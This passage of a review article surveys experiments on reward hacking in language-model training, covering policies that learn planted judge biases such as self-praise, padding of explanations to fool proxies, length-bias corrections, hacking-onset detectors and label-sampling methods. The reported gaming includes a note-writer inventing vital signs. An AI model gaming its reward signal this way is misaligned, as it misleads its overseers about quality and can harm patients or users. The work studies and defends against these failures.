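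They defined the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which the average proxy reward exceeds the average clean reward by a set margin and a set share of the top-scoring answers show the planted feature. They tried 12 combinations, with margins from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and took the most common result. Because the bonus is 0.5, the gap between the average rewards is half the share of answers that earn it, so these margins correspond to 16% to 24% of answers. The onset therefore marks when the feature spreads, and quality may start to fall earlier or later.

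In six of the eight runs, the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean reward stalled or fell:

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset step (range) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
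| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |

*The benchmark for the HealthBench runs is HealthBench itself, on which the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the clean judge alone. For the VerInstruct runs it is IFBench, with 31.7 and 33.3.*

The biases for tone and words eliminated most of what the HealthBench policy would have gained from clean training, and self-praise left it worse than before training. On VerInstruct, every planted bias that the policy exploited left it worse than before training. In both datasets, self-praise appeared last and did the most damage, so a developer who inspected only the first few hundred steps would have missed it.

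### Why the policy finds some biases early

The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly a feature was associated with success early in training. Wang and colleagues took the answers from the first 60 steps, before any run's onset, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. They divided the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio above 1 means that successful answers were more likely to have the feature.

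Within each dataset, onset came earlier when the odds ratio was higher, as the covariance rule predicts. A feature that accompanies good answers benefits from their higher scores as well as the bonus, while the lower scores of bad answers offset part of the bonus for a feature that accompanies them. A spurious correlation in the early data can therefore help lead a policy to exploit a flaw in its judge.

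The relationship between odds ratio and onset is weaker than the paper suggests. It doesn't hold across datasets, since words on VerInstruct had the highest odds ratio (1.09) but a later onset than two of the HealthBench biases. The researchers also varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 in two runs, format on VerInstruct and words on HealthBench, and concluded that the relationship was robust. But at two of the three bonus sizes, the run with the higher odds ratio had the later onset. A larger bonus did make the onset earlier in both runs, moving it from step 133 to step 70 for words.

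The odds ratio alone is also too weak to explain the longest delays. Suppose that half of the answers without self-praise succeed, and that a success scores 1 and a failure 0. At HealthBench's ratio of 0.57, about 36% of the answers with self-praise succeed, so self-praise lowers the average clean reward by 0.14 and adds a bonus of 0.5. Under an exact tilt, it would then take about 1.4 times as long to spread as a feature unrelated to success, but its actual onset came almost seven times later than the onset for tone. Self-praise was probably also rarer at the start, and policy gradient reinforces rare behavior slowly.

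The researchers also attribute the absence of hacking in two runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, to rarity. In both, the proxy and clean rewards stayed close throughout. The researchers expect that the policy would need much longer training to find these biases, but they didn't test this, so the runs don't show that such biases are safe.

After the onset, features spread faster when the policy could produce them more easily. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the rigid format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when the researchers asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers, regardless of the bonus size.

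In a related experiment, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents on prompts in which a superficial cue often appeared with tasks that called for the search tool, and varied how often it did. When at least 80% of the prompts with the cue were search tasks, the agents learned to search whenever they saw it, even on math problems. At 70% or below, they mostly didn't. The paper leaves open whether this threshold holds for other cues. Adding a reward for using a tool only when necessary removed the habit without reducing accuracy.

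When the onset of hacking is known, researchers can also test methods for detecting it. Wang and colleagues gave several detectors the answers, proxy scores and rubrics from training but withheld the clean scores. The best detector, an agent that compares answers from different stages of training, estimated the onset with an average error of 20 steps over the six runs. A simpler monitor that examined 16 evenly spaced steps separately found no hacking in three of the runs. It did no better when it could also see the proxy scores, which is unsurprising because the proxy score also rises when training succeeds.

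### Seven flawed proxies and an exact answer

A clean judge is still a language model with its own biases. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) instead uses a task in which a program can compute the true reward. In this task, rules allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether a message contains personal information. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can try them all and list which features settled any decision. The policy, again Qwen3-4B, explains a decision in a few sentences. Its true reward is high if the explanation cites the features that settled the decision and low if it omits them or adds irrelevant ones.

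The researchers built seven proxies, each with a different flaw. Before training any policy, they measured each proxy's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They then trained for 150 steps on each proxy, starting from a model with a true reward of 0.731:

| Proxy | Flaw | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
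| Exact reward | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Coarse features | Treats similar features as the same | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | Uses a language model to find the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.193 | 0.692 |
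| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.453 | 0.714 |

*Two values are from two runs with different random seeds.*

The policy exploited the sufficiency and recall-only proxies by padding its explanations with extra features. An explanation that cites every feature always includes the ones that matter, and neither proxy penalizes the rest. In the two sufficiency runs, the average number of cited features rose from between five and six to about eight, while the explanations became slightly shorter, so monitoring for longer answers would have missed the padding. In the first of these runs, the proxy reward on new cases was 0.94, while the true reward was 0.667.

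The outcome-only proxy failed because nearly every explanation stated the right decision and got a perfect score. In 137 of the 150 steps, no answer scored above its group's average, so the policy learned nothing. Its true reward drifted slightly below the starting value.

The noisy proxy also left the policy worse than at the start. Its random errors don't cancel out as they usually would, because misreading the features tends to lower the score of an accurate explanation more than that of a poor one. When each of ten features is misread 15% of the time, about 80% of explanations have at least one misread feature. At a 5% rate, the final true reward was 0.821, close to the result with the exact reward.

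The harmless proxies got the level of the scores wrong but mostly got their order right. The proxy with outdated rules scored explanations more than 0.3 too low, yet training on it worked as well as training on the exact reward. An error that lowers all of a group's scores equally has no effect in GRPO, just as a constant offset has no effect under the tilt. The LLM judge initially overrated the model's explanations, and the researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit it. But its selection error was low, and it did no measurable harm in the one run they tried. The coarse proxy was harmless in one run but caused a loss of 0.065 in the other, slightly more than the researchers' limit for calling a proxy harmless.

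In this experiment, the true reward a policy lost was roughly proportional to its proxy's selection error times the share of steps in which the policy learned anything. The slope was 1.81 for proxies that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. For example, the recall-only and noisy proxies have almost identical selection errors. The recall-only policy lost nearly as much true reward as the noisy one, even though it learned something in only half of its steps and the noisy one learned in all of them. An overrating proxy is probably worse because it rewards a particular bad behavior that the policy can adopt, while an underrating one mostly wastes good examples.

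Arunkumar and colleagues fitted these slopes after the fact, so they repeated the work with different software, a second model (Phi-3.5-mini) and other training settings. The sufficiency proxy caused a loss in all ten new runs, and in seven the loss exceeded two standard errors. Overrating proxies again had the steeper slope. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. None of the several explanations they had written down in advance, such as the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision, accounted for the difference. A check before training can therefore identify a proxy that invites padding, but it can't yet predict how much the padding will reduce quality.

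In a replication, a longer warm-up made Phi-3.5-mini better at the task, and the loss from the sufficiency proxy then rose from 0.017 to 0.087. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of experiments on flawed checkers, also concludes that a policy cannot exploit a checker's flaw if it is too weak to produce the responses that the flaw rewards. This fits the slow spread of the rigid format in CHERRL. A test on a small model may therefore give false reassurance about a more capable one.

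### How well a chosen true reward represents people

Researchers choose the true reward in these experiments, and its errors may differ from people's or overlap with the proxy's. Gao and colleagues built both their gold model and their proxies from GPT-3 models, and they warn that the errors of different reward models may be correlated. If both overrated long answers, longer answers would raise both scores, so the curves would show an improvement and the experiment would understate overoptimization. The experiment also leaves out the difference between the answers raters choose and the answers they want.

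An exact reward avoids shared errors but can still miss what people care about. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their trained models on 80 decisions under real, published access rules. The padding model cited nearly every relevant feature and had the highest average score, 0.779, while the two models trained on the exact reward scored 0.740 and 0.745. These differences are within the margin of error, but the formula hardly penalized padding on these rules, though a person reading the explanations might have disliked it.

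Scores based on a correct answer key can still be misleading if the model has already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* describes a dispute over why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on a set of math problems after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. One proposed explanation is memorization, because the model could reconstruct more than half of the problems from their first 60%. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on a newer test. Other researchers point to details of the training method, and the question is still open.

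Two of the CHERRL researchers scored answers from 24 randomly chosen training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. That is fairly close agreement, but an average absolute difference doesn't show whether the judge favored a particular kind of answer, which is the type of error a policy can exploit.

A second automated evaluator gave a conflicting result. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers, the VerInstruct policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, while the policy trained with the clean judge scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator gives higher scores to the same patterns that the planted bias rewarded.

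## Experiments that remove a known bias and then optimize

CHERRL leaves its planted biases in place to see how they affect the policy. Developers who know about a bias normally try to remove it first, for example by subtracting a length penalty from the reward or retraining the reward model on examples in which length doesn't matter. They then check that the bias is gone and optimize against the corrected proxy. Several groups have studied how such corrections affect the optimized policy, mostly for length, which is easy to measure.

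### Penalizing length during training

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with GRPO. The proxy reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times, then tested the policies on abilities that the penalty doesn't target. One test was TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model had to answer in its own words while stating the probability that it was right. Another test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

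| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU held steady. But under the stronger penalty, the model answered far fewer trivia questions correctly and became slightly more confident. Training without a penalty changed neither measure, so the penalty caused both changes. A developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have missed them.

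This is a case of what Lamparth and colleagues call substitution, since another spurious feature rose while quality fell. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes up tokens, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. They didn't test whether the policy's reward came to depend more on confidence.

The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for this mechanism. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy. Dropping hedges would make a model sound surer, but it wouldn't obviously make its trivia answers less accurate. The four runs with the stronger penalty varied a lot (the 95% interval for accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52), and the changes under the weaker penalty were mostly within the noise. The experiment covers one policy,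 one reward model and one set of training prompts.

A policy can substitute one spurious feature for another only if the proxy rewards several, and this reward model apparently does. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of it in which 10 of 17 candidate features raised the score even though a stronger language model judged that they made responses worse. The 10 included triple spaces between words and invented quotations from named officials.

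The features also have to be correlated, but the direction of the correlation can depend on the data. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, using only posts where other users had said yes. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty would favor sycophancy on these posts. Other research they cite found the opposite relationship, with a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also showing more of the other. In the GRPO runs, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected.

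In 2024, Park, Rafailov and others penalized length in direct preference optimization (DPO) by adding a fixed bonus per token to the implied reward that DPO fits to people's choices. When people choose the longer answer, the bonus accounts for part of the choice, so training does less to make that answer more likely.

In their experiments with ordinary DPO, the implied reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the trained policy's responses. The bonus made responses shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in implied reward on the policy's own responses in 11 of the 12 settings with a bonus.

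Its effect on quality is less clear. On a summarization task at β = 20, the policy's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, fell from about 56% to about 45%. The original paper calls this drop insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Other settings showed no clear change. The disagreement is hard to resolve because each setting had only one training run.

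### A correlation that disappears overall and reverses within prompts

A developer can also correct a reward model's scores after training. *Post-hoc calibration*, a method published in 2025, fits a smooth curve of average score against length over many responses, then subtracts the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score. The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length.

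Lamparth and colleagues tested this method on five reward models. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and kept the one with the highest corrected score. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length over all responses from 0.316 to 0.037.

But best-of-64 only compares answers to the same prompt, and the correlation among those answers behaved differently. Lamparth and colleagues also tested Fein and colleagues' method (the "probe" in the table), which finds the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long from short answers to the same prompt and removes it.

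| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, original | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
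| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

*Win rates compare the selected answers with those the uncorrected reward model selected, adjusted for length. All results are for AlpacaEval.*

Calibration turned a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. This can happen when scores rise more steeply with length between prompts than among answers to the same prompt. Suppose that half of the variation in length is between prompts and half is among answers to the same prompt. Between prompts, scores rise by 0.6 per unit of length, because questions that call for long answers also tend to get well-scored ones. Among answers to the same prompt, they rise by only 0.2. The overall slope is 0.4. Subtracting it brings the overall slope to zero but leaves a slope of −0.2 among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers that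 selection compares.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, all five reward models instead gave higher scores to longer answers to the same problem after calibration. In the four newer models, this preference was stronger than any length preference they had started with. The likely reason is that hard problems get long answers and low scores, which makes the overall slope of score against length lower than the slope within a problem. Subtracting the overall slope then adds a bonus for length. For the RM-RB2 model, the accuracy of the selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

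The damage to quality was otherwise small and didn't follow the size of the reversal. The smallest Skywork model had the largest reversal but selected slightly better answers after calibration. RM-RB2 did worst after the probe, even though the probe had removed nearly all of the model's length correlation. So a near-zero correlation among answers to the same prompt is a better target than a near-zero overall correlation, but it doesn't guarantee better choices.

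The paper that introduced the calibration reports larger and more favorable effects on trained policies. DPO with the calibrated scores raised length-adjusted win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points over DPO with the original ones. Because this result comes from full training, it is better evidence than best-of-64 for whether the method helps overall. But the paper reports only an average for eight other benchmarks, so a drop on one kind of task, like the drop on GSM8K, wouldn't be visible.

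### Raising the strength of a correction step by step

The clearest experiment on partial corrections uses a critic as the reward. PPO normally trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict from an unfinished answer the reward for the finished one, and developers discard it after training. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on about 563,000 math solutions that a program had checked against an answer key. They then froze it and used its predictions as the only reward to further train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

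The critic ranked solutions well but was biased toward shorter ones. Among solutions to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect, length and score had a correlation of −0.43. In an early run that optimized the raw score, solutions became 73% shorter within 100 steps. By step 230, accuracy on held-out problems had fallen by 32 points.

To remove the bias, Li and colleagues measured how the score changes with length separately among correct and incorrect solutions, then subtracted the average of the two curves. They separated the groups because long solutions are more often wrong, so a single curve would also have removed some of the score's valid information about correctness. One run used the uncorrected score, two used a correction held constant beyond a certain length, and the last used the full correction. The *strength* of the correction is how much it varies among eight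 solutions to a problem, as a share of the average score gap between correct and incorrect solutions.

| Strength | Training steps | Change in length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

*Accuracy is on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The model scored 21.2% before this training, and training on the answer key peaked at 25.0%.*

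The policy shortened its solutions when a weak correction left a preference for short ones, and lengthened them when a strong correction left a preference for long ones. The runs lasted for different numbers of steps, so the sizes of the changes aren't strictly comparable, but the reversal of direction is clear. Every run lost accuracy after its peak, and three of the four ended below their starting accuracy.

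The strongest correction varies by 0.237 from the shortest solutions to the longest, nearly as much as the 0.256 that being correct adds to the score on average. The correction is meant to cancel an equally large bias in the critic. Where it cancels too much or too little, a policy can earn a sizable part of the reward for a correct solution just by changing the length. A single curve also can't fit both correct and incorrect solutions. Even after the correction that Li and colleagues finally adopted, longer solutions scored lower among correct ones (a correlation of −0.26) and higher among incorrect ones (+0.22).

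In the run with the strongest correction, the policy learned to pad its solutions. The number of times a solution stated its answer rose from about 2 to 68, and by the end 97% of solutions ran into the length limit. Two common warning signs were missing, since accuracy on the training problems didn't fall and the critic's average raw score stayed within 0.075 of the true share of correct solutions. A decline appeared only in held-out accuracy, which was measured with a longer length limit.

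### Why a continuous reward leaks and what a threshold changes

If a continuous reward still depends on length after correction, that dependence affects every comparison between a longer and a shorter answer. Suppose lengths follow a normal distribution, length is unrelated to the rest of the score, and the corrected score still rises by 0.05 for each standard deviation of length. The exponential tilt then lengthens the average answer by 0.05β standard deviations, which is 0.2 at β = 4 and 2 at β = 40, so the correction slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Li and colleagues used no KL penalty, so the total optimization pressure kept growing for as long as they trained.

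Their final method replaced the corrected score with a reward of 1 if that score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. They fitted the correction and the threshold once, on 512 checked solutions. A solution already above the threshold gains nothing from a higher score. The tilt multiplies the odds of an accepted solution by e^β but leaves the mix among accepted solutions unchanged. As β grows without limit, the policy approaches the base policy restricted to accepted solutions. If those are 0.1 standard deviations shorter than average, selection can't shorten the average by more than that.

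The results fit this account. In three runs of 310 to 378 steps, length stayed within 13% of its starting value, even though the strength of the correction was 91%, far above that of any run with a continuous reward. Accuracy averaged 41.1% over four test sets, compared with 41.8% for training on the answer key and 40.0% before training. However, no thresholded run exceeded 26.2% on AIME 2026, while the continuous reward briefly reached 29.2%.

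The length correction is still needed with a threshold. With a threshold alone, solutions became 20% shorter in 100 steps. If the critic underrates long solutions, correct long solutions fall below the threshold more often than correct short ones, so the accepted solutions are shorter on average than they should be.

A threshold also doesn't distinguish correct accepted solutions from wrong ones. Suppose the model never solves a problem, but 5% of its wrong solutions score above the cut. At β = 4, that share rises to 74% and the reward rises with it, while accuracy stays at zero. Something like this happened on a small scale. The share of solutions that earned the reward started about one percentage point above the true share of correct ones and ended about five points above it. The critic ranked solutions as well as before, so the problem was the threshold, which had been fitted on the starting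 policy's solutions and no longer suited the new ones.

Li and colleagues also found a case where the critic failed. When they limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, over 99% were unfinished, and only 21% of those the critic accepted were correct. A check that took less compute had been misleading because it used solutions written under a longer limit, which had room to finish. When the critic scored only the first 1,024 tokens of those solutions, 88% of the ones it accepted were correct in the end. In a run with the 1,024-token limit and the raw critic score, training accuracy rose from 5.5% to 19.3% while held-out accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

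### Training the reward model to ignore spurious features

Subtracting a length curve requires knowing that length is the problem. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method meant to avoid this requirement. A language model lists the features that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites existing answers to make one of these features better or worse. The reward model trains on pairs of original and rewritten answers, with the better version marked as preferred.

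Crome also adds pairs that the reward model should score equally. The researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is useful, and label the pair a tie. The answers still differ in features such as length and style, and the reward model learns not to reward these differences without anyone having to list the spurious features in advance.

On RewardBench, a benchmark for picking the better of two answers, Crome was 87.8% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary reward model. Both were built on Gemma-2-9B. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning questions. On difficult chat questions, Crome was sometimes slightly worse than RRM, an earlier method that also trains on altered pairs. It was better than RRM on 21 of 23 tests in which answers were rewritten without changing their meaning.

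Training with ties did better than training only on the rewritten answers, so what the model learns from ties seems to carry over to real questions to some extent. This isn't guaranteed, because a reward model could learn to score all irrelevant answers equally and still favor long answers among relevant ones.

The 2025 paper tested best-of-N by having Crome and an ordinary reward model each choose from 32 responses by a Gemma model. GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the ordinary model's choice 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. Best-of-32 is fairly light optimization, with a KL divergence of at most about 2.5. Srivastava and colleagues later also trained policies, using three rounds of DPO on the current policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues report that this gave a length-adjusted win rate of 59.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 52.4% for an uncorrected reward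 model, and slightly shorter answers. This is good evidence that the gains survive moderate training, although it comes from a single policy model.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method that uses no rewritten examples. It splits the reward model's internal summary of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them, the "causal" part. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the split is adjusted to make those predictions fail. Another training term requires the two parts together to preserve the information in the original summary.

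The weakness of this approach is that its only evidence about what is causal is the preference labels. If people chose longer answers more often, length helps to predict their choices. Training then favors removing length from the second part and keeping it in the part that determines the reward, where it would do the most harm. Limiting how much information the causal part can hold may remove weak cues, but the labels alone can't separate a strong spurious cue from real quality. Crome gets extra information from a language model's list of what makes an answer good, so it depends on that list being right.

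Yang and colleagues nevertheless report lower sensitivity to length and sycophancy, and better results from policies trained with PPO on math and dialogue tasks, possibly because length was a weak enough cue in their data to be removed.

### What thirty papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers that propose or test corrections for biases in preference learning. They checked whether each paper measured how the optimized policy changed in true reward and in spurious features other than the one targeted. They found none that reported enough of both to show that a correction had removed a bias without moving the problem elsewhere. None measured how confident the trained policies sounded, although shortening responses is likely to change that.

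In five of the 30, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Two of these are post-hoc calibration and the probe, and the evidence for both comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own best-of-64 tests. Another is a 2025 paper by Bu and others that tested length balancing, which drops or reweights preference pairs until longer answers no longer win more often. After PPO, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with balancing in 25% of comparisons and the one trained without it in 45%. The balanced policy's answers had shrunk to 125 tokens, down from 198 before training, which suggests overcorrection.

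Twelve more papers report that the policy improved but don't adequately track other spurious features. The remaining thirteen don't isolate the effect of the correction on the trained policy. The impossibility result of Lamparth and colleagues shows that scores on a fixed set of labeled responses can't replace these missing measurements. Higher scores do predict better policies to some degree. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

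The survey shows limits in the evidence more than failures of the methods. The twelve positive results still count. One of them, a 2023 method that trains a small side model to absorb the length bias and then discards that model, won about 57% of comparisons judged by people. The standard is also hard to meet. Even the GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues tracked only three spurious features, and they acknowledge that others, such as politeness and formatting, may have changed as well.

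### A judge that stayed calibrated

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* still provides the best evidence that a correction can survive training. Its 27-billion-parameter judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and these estimates stayed close to the truth over 25,600 responses from a changing policy. The researchers had corrected the judge by averaging its results over both orders of the answer options and by fitting two numbers that shift and stretch its probabilities, using 1,024 labeled answers from four other models.

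Training Qwen3-1.7B against this judge raised its accuracy on 500 held-out math problems from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%. Average answer length grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, but it also grew to 1,049 with the answer key, so the extra length was part of learning to solve the problems rather than padding.

The same judge did less well when the researchers trained only on problems the model usually failed. It gave an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct, because the two fitted numbers came from answers of mixed difficulty. Correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller difference than the answer key's 1 and 0. The policy still improved, to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, a gap too small to be significant in single runs. The share of wrong answers that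 the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%, so the policy didn't learn to fool it.

The judge's reward was continuous, so by the reasoning about leaks, the policy should have been able to exploit any remaining bias. Differences in the task and the amount of training probably explain much of the contrast.

| Experiment | Task | Amount of optimization | KL penalty weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
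| Lamparth and colleagues, length penalty | General instructions | 600 steps | 0.02 | Accuracy on trivia fell |
| Li and colleagues, continuous reward | Competition math | 89,000 to 263,000 responses | None | Length drifted, gains disappeared |
| Li and colleagues, thresholded reward | Competition math | 317,000 to 387,000 responses | None | About equal to the answer key |
| *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, all problems | Math | 25,600 responses | 0.001 | Equal to the answer key |
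| *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, hard problems | Math | 12,800 responses | 0.001 | Smaller gain, judge too generous |

Both successes are on math problems with a single correct answer, so the judge or critic only has to estimate whether an answer is right, and the researchers could fit their corrections to exact labels. The length penalty experiment used general instructions, where quality has many parts and nobody can list every feature the reward model wrongly favors. The calibrated judge was also much larger than the policy it trained (27 billion parameters against 1.7 billion), which may have made it harder to exploit. That experiment covered only one small model, with one run per reward.

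The KL penalty is unlikely to have protected the calibrated judge. Its weight of 0.001 corresponds to β = 1,000, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the exact tilt at that β would produce almost nothing but the judge's top-scoring answers. The run stopped long before that point, after 25,600 responses. Optimizing the critic's uncorrected score took more than three times as many responses to shorten solutions by 35%. In the critic run with the strongest correction, accuracy peaked at about 113,000 responses and then collapsed.

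## Experiments on where to spend the true labels

The experiments described so far changed the proxy's flaw or how researchers corrected it. A developer can also keep the number of true labels fixed and change which responses get them. Dandapanthula and colleagues compared labeling the base policy's responses, the usual choice, with labeling responses from the envelope, the distribution with the smallest worst-case coverage factor.

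### How envelope sampling works

Since the policies that the labels need to cover depend on the unknown true reward, envelope sampling covers all the policies that would be optimal for some reward close to the judge:

1. Train the base policy against the uncorrected judge. Call the result π_j, the judge-optimized policy.
2. Choose the set of rewards to consider possible. Each is the judge's score plus an error. The errors can have a standard deviation of at most M over the responses of π_j, and the errors on any two responses can differ by at most S.
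3. For each response, find the highest probability that any policy optimized for a reward in this set would give it.
4. Divide these highest probabilities by their sum, so that they form a distribution, and draw the responses to label from it.

The envelope minimizes the worst-case coverage factor. With the envelope as the label distribution, the ratio of a response's highest probability to its probability under that distribution is the same for every response. Any other distribution gives some response less probability than the envelope does, which makes that response's ratio larger.

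Step 3 covers infinitely many rewards, but the answer is a short formula. The reward that most favors a given response adds a bonus to that response and leaves the others alone. If π_j gives the response probability s, the largest bonus that the limits allow is σ(s), the smaller of M/√(s(1−s)) and S. Optimization multiplies the odds of the response by e^(βσ(s)), so its highest probability is

$$\bar\pi=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,e^{-\beta\sigma(s)}}.$$

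The formula requires only s, which developers can compute from the model, and not the true reward.

In the running example, 3% of the base policy's responses are bad, the judge overrates them by 2 points, and optimization at β = 4 raises their share to 63%. Setting M = 1 and S = 2 makes the set of rewards just large enough to include the true reward. Optimizing a reward in this set can multiply the odds of either good or bad responses by up to e⁸, or about 3,000, so either kind can reach a probability above 98%. The envelope therefore gives each kind about half of the labels. With 50 labels, about 25 go to bad responses, compared with one or two when sampling from the base policy, and the worst-case coverage factor falls from 33 to 2.

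A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the researchers use *rejection sampling*. They draw a response from π_j, compute s, and keep the response with probability e^(−βS) times π̄/s, which is higher for responses that π_j gives less often. Rejected responses need no labels, but they can take considerable computation, since the sampler would keep only about one response in 1,500 in the running example. The researchers also show that training against the judge plus a bonus for rare responses produces the envelope without rejections, but they tested this only on problems small enough to enumerate.

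Developers typically can't check that the chosen set contains the true reward, so they must guess the limits. The researchers' rule of thumb is to set M near the typical disagreement between the judge and the true reward on π_j's responses, but measuring that disagreement requires true labels.

### Why rare errors need so many base-policy labels

Suppose again that each label corrects only the response it belongs to, and that K equally likely bad responses together make up a share ε of the base policy's output. If every label went to a randomly drawn bad response, the first draw would always be new, but half of the draws would be repeats once half of the bad responses had labels, and reaching the last one would take K draws on average. Labeling all K would take K(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) draws on average, which is on the order of K log K. Only a fraction ε of base-policy draws are bad responses,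 so base-policy labeling needs 1/ε times as many labels, or on the order of (K/ε) log K. This accounts for the roughly 33-fold difference in the earlier example with 100 bad responses.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no label distribution can beat the order of K log K in this setting, and that the envelope achieves it when β is large enough. But the theorem treats all good responses as one, which matters because the envelope can't distinguish a harmless rare response from a harmful one before anybody labels it. In a simulation with four bad responses that the judge overrated to different degrees, the envelope needed 16 labels to remove more than 90% of the regret with one good response, 32 with five, and 64 with thirteen.

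A language model can give far more responses than anyone could label, so envelope sampling can work on a real model only if labeling one response also improves the proxy's scores for similar ones, as changing a rubric can.

### Clinical notes with eight labels

In the clinical experiment, the editing model rewrote the judge's rubric once from eight base-policy notes and once from eight envelope notes on the same conversations. The researchers then trained the note-writer against each revised judge. They repeated the experiment three times and scored 64 new notes per repetition.

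| Training updates | Notes with invented vital signs, base-policy labels | Notes with invented vital signs, envelope labels | Quality, base-policy labels | Quality, envelope labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.651 |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.663 | 0.659 |
| 64 | 15.1% | 2.1% | 0.589 | 0.666 |
| 128 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.563 | 0.658 |

*The percentages count notes with three or more invented vital signs. Quality is GPT-5.6 Terra's rating from 0 to 1.*

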